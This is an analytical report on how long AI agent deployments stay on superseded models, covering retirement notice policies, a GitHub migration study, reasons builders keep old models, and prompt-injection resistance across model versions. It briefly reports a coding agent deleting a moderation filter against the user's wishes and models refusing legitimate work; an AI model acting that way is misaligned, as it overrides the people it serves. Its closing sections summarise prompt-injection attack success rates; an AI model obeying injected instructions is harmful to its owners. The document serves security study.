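The advisories record when a fix became available but not when users installed it, so we can't tell from them how long a typical deployment remained exposed. Some updates also give users a reason to wait. OpenClaw 2.0 moved conversations into a new database, and Help Net Security advised users to make a verified backup before upgrading. A user who returned to an older, file-based version would have to restore archived transcripts with the newer software, and conversations created after the upgrade would not appear in the older version.

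## How long do applications stay on superseded models?

A working agent often keeps its model until someone changes the setting, so it can stay on a superseded model until the provider retires it, and many applications stay that long. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of open-source projects' migrations from retired models came after the provider had shut the model down. There is much less evidence about applications that call a superseded model while it is still available.

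### How much notice do deployers get?

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a model, about three times Anthropic's minimum of 60 days. The Anthropic retirements that Kim studied had 60 to 114 days' notice.

Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for each generally available Gemini model and announces the exact date later. For the Gemini 2.0 family, the earliest date was one year after release. According to Kim, Google doesn't publish the dates of those later announcements, so outsiders can't work out how much notice customers had of the exact shutdown date.

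Cloud hosts can keep older models available for longer or shorter periods. On Azure, Microsoft offers generally available versions of OpenAI's models for at least 12 months. After that, only customers who have already deployed a version can keep using it, for another six months.

DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets a notice period of only 14 days. The company emails customers and hides the model from its control panel a week later. After another week, requests to the model return a "not found" error. DigitalOcean may adjust these periods for commercial models to match the provider's schedule. It withdrew Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, the day Anthropic retired them.

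| Company | Minimum notice or availability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | Earliest shutdown date published in advance; at least two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft Azure | 12 months of availability, plus six for existing customers |
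| DigitalOcean | 14 days, adjustable for commercial models |

Providers don't always keep to these minimums. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of what it promises for generally available models. OpenAI did not say that its exception for safety or compliance applied. One user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

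Deployers who follow a provider's advice may soon have to switch models again. In July 2026, OpenAI told users of a March 2025 transcription snapshot to switch to one from December 2025. Thirty-seven days later, it announced that it would withdraw the replacement. DigitalOcean at one point recommended Llama 4 Maverick to customers losing Llama 3.3 on 18 August, then withdrew Maverick on 10 November.

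Some models also remain available after retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it in its app for paying users and offered API access on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it has not promised to keep every model available after retirement.

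### GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT but not the API

OpenAI often removes a model from its own apps long before removing it from the API. In mid-September 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex on 14 October, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026) reported. The removal covered every subscription plan. Codex users had about four weeks to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

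OpenAI probably removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on schedule, but the evidence is indirect. A later OpenAI help page on ChatGPT's model choices lists GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* up to 30 October have no entry for the removal.

GPT-5.5 had no API retirement date as of 18 November. If OpenAI gives the promised six months' notice, the model will stay in the API until at least the second half of May 2027, seven months after it was due to leave ChatGPT.

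An agent's access to an old model can depend on how its owner signs in. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex only for people signed in with a ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of its release notes, the model stayed in the API and in Codex sessions that used an API key. If OpenAI applied the same rule to GPT-5.5, an OpenClaw agent with an API key could keep calling the model, while one that relied on a ChatGPT subscription might have had to switch.

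OpenAI advised GPT-5.4 users to update saved settings, workspace defaults, custom agents and scheduled tasks before the cutoff. An old model can remain configured in much the same places in OpenClaw.

OpenAI's other recent models show how far apart the two dates can be:

| Model | Removal from ChatGPT | API shutdown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 for most users | 11 December 2026 | 301 days |
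| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 for most users | 14 January 2027 for the last snapshots | 335 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 386 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 107 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | None announced by 18 November | Unknown |

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, it said nothing would change in the API for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). It said the same about GPT-5.1. The o3 date comes from The Decoder, which reported a 90-day notice period in ChatGPT.

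OpenAI now removes models from ChatGPT quickly. It plans to remove GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, 167 days after releasing it on 9 July. OpenAI said it would generally retire models that are "two generations back" to free computing capacity, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. By contrast, GPT-5.1 will have been in the API for about 504 days when OpenAI shuts it down, counting from the date in its snapshot name.

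### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a large group of older API models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Kim called it the largest deprecation notice to date. One of the models, `gpt-4-0613`, was a snapshot from June 2023, so a program could have called the same version for more than three years.

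The shutdown very likely went ahead. By 18 November OpenAI had dropped these models from its list of upcoming retirements, and DigitalOcean lists 26 October as the end of its support for o1 and o3-mini. However, OpenAI's API changelog has no entry for the shutdown up to 5 November, though it has one for the Assistants API shutdown on 26 August.

### When do projects leave a retired model?

Kim studied retirements using GitHub, a site where many developers store their code. Each saved change, or commit, has a date and usually a short message explaining it. Kim searched messages from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired models and services together with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

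Software then matched 5,139 of these commits to official retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down, so Kim could compare each commit's date with the shutdown date.

Two researchers independently checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated a list of models or mentioned a model's name for an unrelated reason. The researchers agreed closely on five of their six questions, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

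These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it. To correct for this, Kim weighted each group of commits by how often the researchers had found real moves in it. The correction raised the share of late moves from 72% in the raw data to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

In the raw data, the median commit came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the provider's announcement. Of the late commits, 9% came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

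Popular projects were no better prepared. After Kim excluded projects that mainly list or route models, between 80% and 82% of moves were late at every level of popularity. Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of moves were late both at the first retirement and at later ones, though the median delay for late moves fell from 45 days to 22.

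A late commit doesn't necessarily mean an application broke. The two researchers classed 40% of genuine late moves as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Most of the rest tidied model lists. Kim's method would also count a project as late if it had stopped using the model months earlier and only cleaned up its code afterwards.

In 14 of 180 genuine moves, the application had hidden the error from its users. Some applications returned an empty result or switched to a demonstration mode, and one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

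### Are agents any quicker to move?

Kim found no sign that agents move earlier than simpler applications. Of 506 commits in code that used tools or agent calls, 72% came after shutdown, compared with 73% for applications that only sent prompts. These shares do not include the correction for false matches.

Agents needed more work than prompt-only applications. The median agent commit changed five files and added 63 lines of code, compared with two files and six lines for prompt-only applications. The 63-line figure may be too low, because the medians for agents and other complex applications ranged from 224 to 411 added lines in the smaller hand-checked sample.

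Part of the work of switching models comes from how developers store the model's name. In 94% of the commits, they edited source code, not just configuration or documentation. A few projects already sent requests through a layer such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter, which makes it easier for a program to switch models. Those projects still made 70% of their moves late, so the layer didn't noticeably help them move on time.

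The agent figures are less informative about people who run a ready-made framework. Kim identified agents from the contents of public code changes and didn't separate third-party frameworks from software that developers had built themselves. If a dental practice changes the model in its own OpenClaw configuration file, the change normally doesn't appear on GitHub. Such owners could switch models sooner than Kim's developers because they have only one setting to change, or later because nobody maintains the installation.

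An application can leave a retired model and still end up on a superseded one. Only 8% of moves that named a destination went to another provider, and Kim gives GPT-4 Turbo Preview to GPT-4o as a typical move within one company. The study counted commits for that retirement only from late August 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, so projects that made this move went from one superseded model to another. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-4o for shutdown in January 2027. Kim doesn't report how common this move was.

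### Does longer notice lead to earlier moves?

Longer notice went with fewer late moves in Kim's data, but the size of the effect is uncertain. After correction, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The contrast is largest between Claude 3 Haiku, which had 60 days' notice and 86% late moves, and OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice and 14%. (Kim's text gives 13% for the latter.)

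Kim estimated the relationship with a logistic regression, which models the odds that a move comes after shutdown. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If $p_1$ is the late share with $n_1$ days of notice, the model predicts the share $p_2$ with $n_2$ days as follows:

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{-1.52}$$

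If a provider triples its notice from 60 to 180 days, the last term is $3^{-1.52}$, or about 0.19. A late share of 86% corresponds to odds of about 6.1. Multiplying those odds by 0.19 gives about 1.16, which is a late share of 54%.

The prediction depends on how Kim handled the data. With the correction for false matches, the coefficient is −1.36 and the predicted share is 58%. When Kim added Google's retirements, treating the advance dates as a year's notice, the coefficient shrank to −0.95, which gives a predicted share of 68%.

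Actual retirements don't follow the curve closely:

| Retirement | Notice in days | Commits | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
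| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

The three models with 181 to 183 days' notice had late shares of 59%, 79% and 97%, all above the predicted 54%. When Kim's figures are pooled, late moves made up about 86% of commits for the five Anthropic retirements with 60 to 76 days' notice and about 78% for the five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days, a modest difference for roughly three times the notice.

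Much of the apparent effect comes from the Assistants API, which is a service for building assistants rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, and they may have started early because the job was large. Notice periods also differ by provider, so differences in customers' habits or in how each company communicates could explain part of the gap.

Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and late share was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06. If notice made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 6% of the time. The regression result looks far more certain because it is based on thousands of individual commits, but those commits cover only a few different notice periods.

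How firm a shutdown date is may also affect when projects switch models. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and projects kept leaving the model at a fairly steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July. There was no rush in the week after shutdown, whereas fixes ran at 25 times their earlier weekly rate in the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had cut off access gradually or whether these projects depended less on the model.

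### How long does the older model actually run?

The 39 days after shutdown are not 39 more days on the old model. Unless another host still serves it, the agent can't call the model during that time. It may be broken, unused or running on a fallback. The time that an application spends on a superseded model is

$$E = \min(t_{\text{adopt}},\, t_{\text{shutdown}}) - t_{\text{successor}}$$

where $t_{\text{successor}}$ is the release date of the next model, $t_{\text{adopt}}$ is the day the application switches and $t_{\text{shutdown}}$ is the day its host stops serving the old model. For anyone who moves late, the host's calendar fixes the result.

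An agent that calls GPT-5 until OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026 will have used a superseded model for about 393 days, counting from 13 November 2025, the date in the GPT-5.1 snapshot's name. That is longer than the 295 days in the earlier Opus 4.6 example.

Kim's 82% applies only to the study's sample, not to all applications. The study left out commits made more than 30 days before a retirement announcement, so a developer who adopted GPT-5.1 in the week of its release, seven months before OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement, would not appear in it. Kim also missed abandoned projects and commits whose messages didn't name the old model, and GitHub's search limits cut off results from some of the busiest months.

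The study covers projects that still had a retired model in their code around the time of the announcement and later removed it. It has no data on applications that still call a superseded model. Kim also didn't measure safety, so the late moves don't show how many agents went without a useful safeguard.

### Usage of Claude Opus 4.6 after its successors

Routing services can show some of the use that Kim couldn't observe. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to various hosts and publishes the public applications that send the most traffic to each model. On 7 November 2026, 205 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, OpenRouter listed these applications for Opus 4.6, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process:

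| Application | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.8 billion |
| OpenClaw | 43 billion |
| Hermes Agent | 31.4 billion |
| cyberstrike | 9.61 billion |
| SillyTavern | 9.55 billion |

The three largest are agent frameworks. Claude Code is Anthropic's own, while OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, are third-party frameworks that work with many models. OpenClaw accounts for about 29% of the tokens from these five applications.

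Customers had newer options on the same service, including Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The newest cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6, so a lower listed price per token doesn't explain why these agents stayed on the older model.

The token counts can't show how many agents stayed on Opus 4.6, because one busy coding agent can use more tokens than thousands of small mail agents. OpenRouter also doesn't state the period the counts cover, and if they start at the model's launch in February, some of the tokens date from before Opus 4.7 existed. Without matching figures for the newer models, we can't calculate what share of OpenClaw's traffic still goes to Opus 4.6. In November, OpenRouter was reporting the model's speed and its success in answering requests over the previous three days, so it was still in use then.

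Figures for chat apps are a poor substitute for data on agents, because OpenAI can move chat users to a new default model, whereas a program calls whichever model its configuration specifies. Shortly before GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users.

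Open-weight models on private machines are even harder to count. Neither Kim's commits nor OpenRouter's traffic figures cover them, and no shutdown date forces their operators to make a visible change. Researchers could scan the internet for servers that reveal which models they hold, but a scan would miss machines behind a firewall and wouldn't show whether an agent was using the model.

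## Why do agent builders keep older models?

OpenRouter's traffic figures show that agents keep calling Opus 4.6, but nobody seems to have surveyed builders about why they keep it. The nearest substitute is the set of commits that Kim collected, of which 13% mention cost, 8% change a prompt and 7.5% mention a changed request parameter. These commits come from developers who did eventually leave a model, so they are only a rough guide to why others stay.

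### Pinning is standard advice

Software engineers usually want a program to behave tomorrow as it did today. A model alias, a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, makes that harder. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher et al., 2025) lists "No Model Version Pinning" among five common code smells in programs that call language models. (A code smell is a coding habit that makes software less reliable or harder to maintain but isn't itself a bug.) The paper's objection to aliases is that "weights, prompts, and safety filters can change without notice". If results shift, the developer can't tell which version produced the earlier ones.

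The researchers ran a detection tool on 200 open-source Python systems and found unpinned calls in 72 of them, or 36%. Of the 23 alerts they checked by hand, 22 were correct. The other 64% of systems may also contain unpinned calls, because the study did not measure how many the tool missed. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fault in a larger catalogue of nine and estimates that an extended version of the tool catches about 72% of all the faults it looks for.

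Pinning an agent to one model snapshot can protect users. If the owner of a mail agent has tested it on one snapshot, an alias could switch the agent to a model that nobody has tested with that mailbox. But pinning blocks every change to the weights, including training that makes a later model harder to attack. The provider's safety filters can still change without notice.

Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend that developers pin the model version and update it through change control, a deliberate process of review and testing. Adding the pin takes a minute, but somebody has to repeat the review for every new model. Many projects probably skip this review, since only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mention an evaluation or regression suite.

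Kim's two coders found that a pinned snapshot was named as the immediate cause of trouble in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. Kim treats this as a lower bound because the coders agreed less on this question than on the others. The count also excludes pinned models that still work, so it doesn't show how many agents a pin currently keeps on an older model.

### An upgrade can break a working agent

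Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what a customer might lose by upgrading. They put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in each request. The questions tested graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and the ability to follow exact instructions. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question 50 times per model, for a total of 135,000 responses.

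Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. For example, a question that one model got right in 45 of 50 tries and its successor in only 30 would normally count. As a check, they shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times and found practically no reliable changes.

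| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
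| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on every test, but it did reliably worse on at least one in twenty questions in each. A builder whose agent depends on tasks like those has a good reason to stay on the older model.

Nearly all of the drop in instruction-following between GPT-5.5 and Sol came from formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking program ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could fail because of differences that a person reading the replies might not notice.

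A quick trial would miss many regressions. When Xu and Wu compared a single answer from each model and looked for questions that went from right to wrong, they caught only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons, and about half of the apparent failures were not reliable regressions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as the new model's confidence, and no single measure identified the regressions on all six benchmarks. A careful builder therefore has to run each important task many times.

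The shares would probably be lower for routine work, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail. They also tested single replies, not agents that take many steps.

Upgrading a model can also make an existing prompt work less well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human and model grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as the human assessors 55.8% of the time on one set of queries, while GPT-5 Mini did so 35.6% of the time. With a second prompt, which used a detailed rubric, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

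Even a minor model update can make a system fail without an error message. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used Mistral-Small 3.1 to score proposals and select the best 30%. After a switch to version 3.2, 59% of the selected set changed, and the new model gave 93% of proposals the same score.

A rejected parameter is easier to spot. Mahmoudi and colleagues advise developers to set the temperature explicitly and to keep it low for repeatable automation. A developer who did this on Opus 4.6 would have to remove the setting for Opus 4.7. The GPT models in Xu and Wu's study don't accept a temperature either. Anthropic has since removed the setting for every Claude model in the API version dated 21 October 2026, so developers who adopt that version have to delete it even if they stay on an older model.

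It's unclear how often these problems delay a switch. Kim found that 93% of migrations replaced the model's name without adding or using a layer that routes requests between models, and relatively few changed a prompt. Either most upgrades needed little work or developers didn't look for regressions, and the data include too few test suites to tell which.

### Price, token use and speed

Builders who stay on Opus 4.6 to save money may be mistaken, because Opus 5.5's list price is 20% lower. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also claims typical workloads cost about 40% less than on Opus 5, because the newer model needs fewer tokens to finish a task.

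Anthropic also cut the charge for reading stored text from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. This matters for agents because their frameworks resend the whole conversation at each step. Reading two million stored tokens during a long job would cost $0.40 instead of $1.00.

Not every upgrade brings this saving. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used 12% fewer tokens per request than GPT-5.5 on knowledge questions but 36% more on instruction-following. GPT-5.5 used almost 50% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the mathematics test. A builder has to measure token use on the agent's own workload to know whether switching will save money, and measuring it costs money too.

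There is less evidence that builders keep older models for speed. In late May 2026, Claude Marketplaces' newsletter *This week in Claude* (2026) explained how Claude Code users could keep Opus 4.6's fast mode after an older setting for it disappeared on 1 June. Some users presumably wanted Opus 4.6 with fast mode, but the newsletter doesn't include numbers. Anthropic began offering fast mode on Opus 4.8 at a lower price that same week, according to its *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026).

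### Did Anthropic withdraw and restore Opus 4.6?

According to an unconfirmed report, Anthropic removed Opus 4.6 in May 2026 and restored it after developers objected. If true, this would be a clear case of builders resisting an upgrade. But there is no good evidence that it happened on the API. Anthropic's deprecation history has no entry for Opus 4.6, and at the end of May the instructions in Claude Marketplaces' newsletter included selecting the model by name.

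The model may have temporarily disappeared from a menu in some app or plan. That would have annoyed people who used the menu, but a program that called `claude-opus-4-6` directly would have kept working. The story therefore doesn't show that customer pressure kept the model available.

### Refusals of legitimate work

Some builders may prefer an older model because the newer one blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic itself recommended Sonnet 4 to customers whose requests were wrongly blocked on Sonnet 4.5. A biology laboratory that followed this advice had a sound reason to use the older model, but it lost that option on Anthropic's own API when the company retired Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026.

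Security researchers could have a similar motive. A penetration tester who used Amazon Bedrock and couldn't get an exemption from Opus 4.7's cyber blocks might stay on Opus 4.6, if that model lacks them. This example is plausible but undocumented.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) records a case of excessive caution in defensive work. A coding agent's safety training led it to delete the code for a filter that moderated usernames, against the user's wishes. The example doesn't show whether an older model would have done better.

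Newer models aren't always stricter. Opus 4.7 refused far fewer simulated AI safety research tasks than Opus 4.6, so a safety researcher could have good reason to upgrade. Refusals hardly seem to matter for ordinary work. Xu and Wu counted only 10 refusals in 45,000 instruction-following responses across the three GPT models and none in the other two tests, though they did not design the tests to trigger safeguards.

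Someone who wants help with malware could also stay on an older model, and their configuration file would look just like the penetration tester's. A provider can only judge the user's purpose from the requests or from a check on the customer. Refusing the check doesn't prove bad intent, because a small firm may object to the paperwork or have clients who require confidentiality. There is no estimate of how many people keep older models for penetration testing or for malware. Attackers with enough technical skill may prefer an open-weight model with its safety training removed, since they can run it without a provider's account checks.

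### Outdated names in new code

A new project can start on an old model if a coding assistant writes an outdated model name into the code. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data cutoffs of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so neither model could have learned the name "Opus 4.6" from its training data. An assistant can still find the current name by checking the provider's documentation.

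A user on Cursor's forum reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models* that Sonnet 4.5 didn't recognise its own name and listed only Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The user suspected that Cursor was serving an older model, but a gap in the training data would explain the answer just as well.

No study appears to have measured how often assistants write outdated model names. The closest evidence concerns software libraries. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. The library versions in the resulting code clustered around popular releases 9 to 31 months older than each model's training cutoff.

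Between 37% and 56% of the tasks with specified versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. In most of these cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended, so the models apparently repeated versions that were common in their training text. Instructions to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, which suggests that telling an assistant to "use the latest model" may not help much unless it can look up the name.

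The analogy with libraries is limited because old library versions usually stay available for download, while providers retire old models. Suppose a developer's assistant has an August 2025 cutoff and suggests a Claude model from nine months earlier. Anthropic had retired its late-2024 models by 19 February 2026, so after that date the developer would get an error on the first run and have to find another model name. OpenAI keeps some models much longer. A developer whose assistant suggested the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 could have used it until October 2026.

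Coding assistants may also help projects replace old models. Kim found that 43% of the matched commits credited a coding assistant as a co-author, but drew no conclusion from this.

People also copy outdated model names from teaching material. In *Which models should we switch to since current model gives message*, a thread on course provider DeepLearning.AI's forum, a learner asked about a warning that a Claude 3.7 Sonnet snapshot was deprecated. Staff replied that they were updating the course notebooks to Sonnet 4.6. Learners who had already copied the code into their own projects would have had to change it themselves.

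### Agents that nobody maintains

Some agents stay on an old model because nobody maintains them. Anthropic emails customers who still use a model it is about to retire, but Kim points out that these notices can go to the account that created the API key, which may belong to a contractor. Several developers in the study learned of a retirement only when their application returned a "not found" error.

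Automation services can make an older model easy to overlook. A small business might use Make, a service that connects apps with little programming, to sort customer enquiries with Claude and then not open the workflow again for a year. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned that workflows using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date and told users to replace the model themselves.

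Kim's data can't show how common abandoned agents are. Fewer than 1% of the projects had GitHub's "archived" label, but owners often abandon a project without adding it. An abandoned agent can keep running on a schedule until the provider retires the model, as long as its API key works and someone pays the bill.

### Telling a choice from neglect

An agent's configuration looks the same whether its owner tested Opus 5.5 last week and rejected it or forgot about the agent in March, and the remedy depends on which happened.

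| Reason for staying | Deliberate? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinned for stability | Usually, at first | A date for reviewing the pin |
| Regressions on important tasks | Yes | Changes to prompts or code, then repeated tests |
| Price or speed | Yes | A cheaper or faster successor |
| Refusals of legitimate work | Yes | An exemption or a more accurate classifier |
| Wish to avoid safeguards | Yes | Account checks or retirement of the model |
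| Outdated name in generated or copied code | No | A visible warning, or a lookup of current names |
| Nobody maintains the agent | No | A notice that reaches the current owner, an automatic switch or retirement |

A lower price won't persuade an owner to switch models if they have forgotten that the agent exists, and an automatic switch could break an agent whose owner had good reason to keep its model. A model that was pinned deliberately can also stay in place after the reason is forgotten, for instance when the developer who chose it leaves and nobody else at the company knows why.

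Other builders keep an older model because their tool doesn't offer a newer one. In *Will Antigravity get Opus 4.8?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Google's coding tool Antigravity still offered nothing newer than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released Opus 4.8. One participant blamed a change in how the newer models split text into tokens, but another called that explanation false. Only Google could add a newer model for people who wanted to stay with Antigravity.

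Among projects that keep a model until retirement, neglect is probably more common than deliberate choice. A team with a good reason to keep an old model would still want to replace it before the shutdown, yet Kim estimates that 82% of moves came after it. That share doesn't measure neglect directly, and it excludes agents whose owners haven't yet faced a shutdown deadline, such as those still on Opus 4.6.

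## Is an agent on an older model less safe?

An agent on an older model is usually easier to hijack through prompt injection. In most of the comparisons below, the newer model resisted hidden instructions better, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. But Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in two of three settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5. A model's age is a much weaker guide to whether it will refuse a malicious user or take actions nobody asked for.

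Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Each card compares several versions on the same attacks. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and has an interest in showing progress, though the security firm Gray Swan supplied many of the attacks.

### Sonnet 4.5 against Sonnet 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in three kinds of work. It tested coding and "computer use", in which the model operates a graphical interface, with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its prompt injections to find a model's weaknesses. For web browsing, it used its own attacker, which had ten tries at each of 389 scenarios.

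The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic switched off its additional safeguards for these runs.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Coding, at least one success in 200 attempts | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 41.8% | 12.0% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 92.9% | 42.9% |
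| Browser, one attempt | 20.45% | 0.24% |
| Browser, at least one success in 10 attempts | 54.24% | 1.29% |

An agent that stayed on Sonnet 4.5 missed a large improvement, especially in the browser. The improvement was much smaller for computer use without extended thinking, where the single-attempt rate fell only from 19.0% to 14.4%.

Anthropic repeated the browser test with its latest safeguards on and extended thinking off. The attacker succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.51% against Sonnet 4.6, so the safeguards removed most of the difference between the versions. But an agent in a third-party framework probably doesn't have all of these safeguards. The main ones are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, and Anthropic describes them as part of its own agent products. The results without safeguards are probably the better guide for someone who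 calls Claude from OpenClaw.

Anthropic later worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. It succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, which had previously had a perfect coding score and whose weights had not changed. The same can happen to any superseded model that stays in use while people keep looking for its weaknesses.

### Why a few percentage points matter

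A low success rate can still be dangerous if an agent meets many attacks. Suppose the dental practice's mail agent receives $n$ malicious messages, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of hijacking it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 20 messages, $P$ is about 18% at a 1% success rate and about 64% at 5%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly describes a 1% rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

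The formula can overstate the risk from repeated attacks because real attempts are not independent. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten tries and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

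The average success rate isn't enough to judge one agent's risk, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic made 2,800 attack attempts against Opus 5 in computer use, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The dental practice's risk depends on whether its agent does something similar to the scenario where attacks succeeded.

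These tests also give the attacker unusual advantages. Anthropic notes that real attackers typically don't know the details of the deployment they target, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. An open framework weakens both protections, because anyone can install a copy of OpenClaw, set it to call Opus 4.6 and rehearse an attack in private. They would still have to guess the owner's tools and settings.

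### Opus 4.8 was a step backwards

Later system cards cover Sonnet 4.6 and four newer models. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.46% | 40.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
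| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

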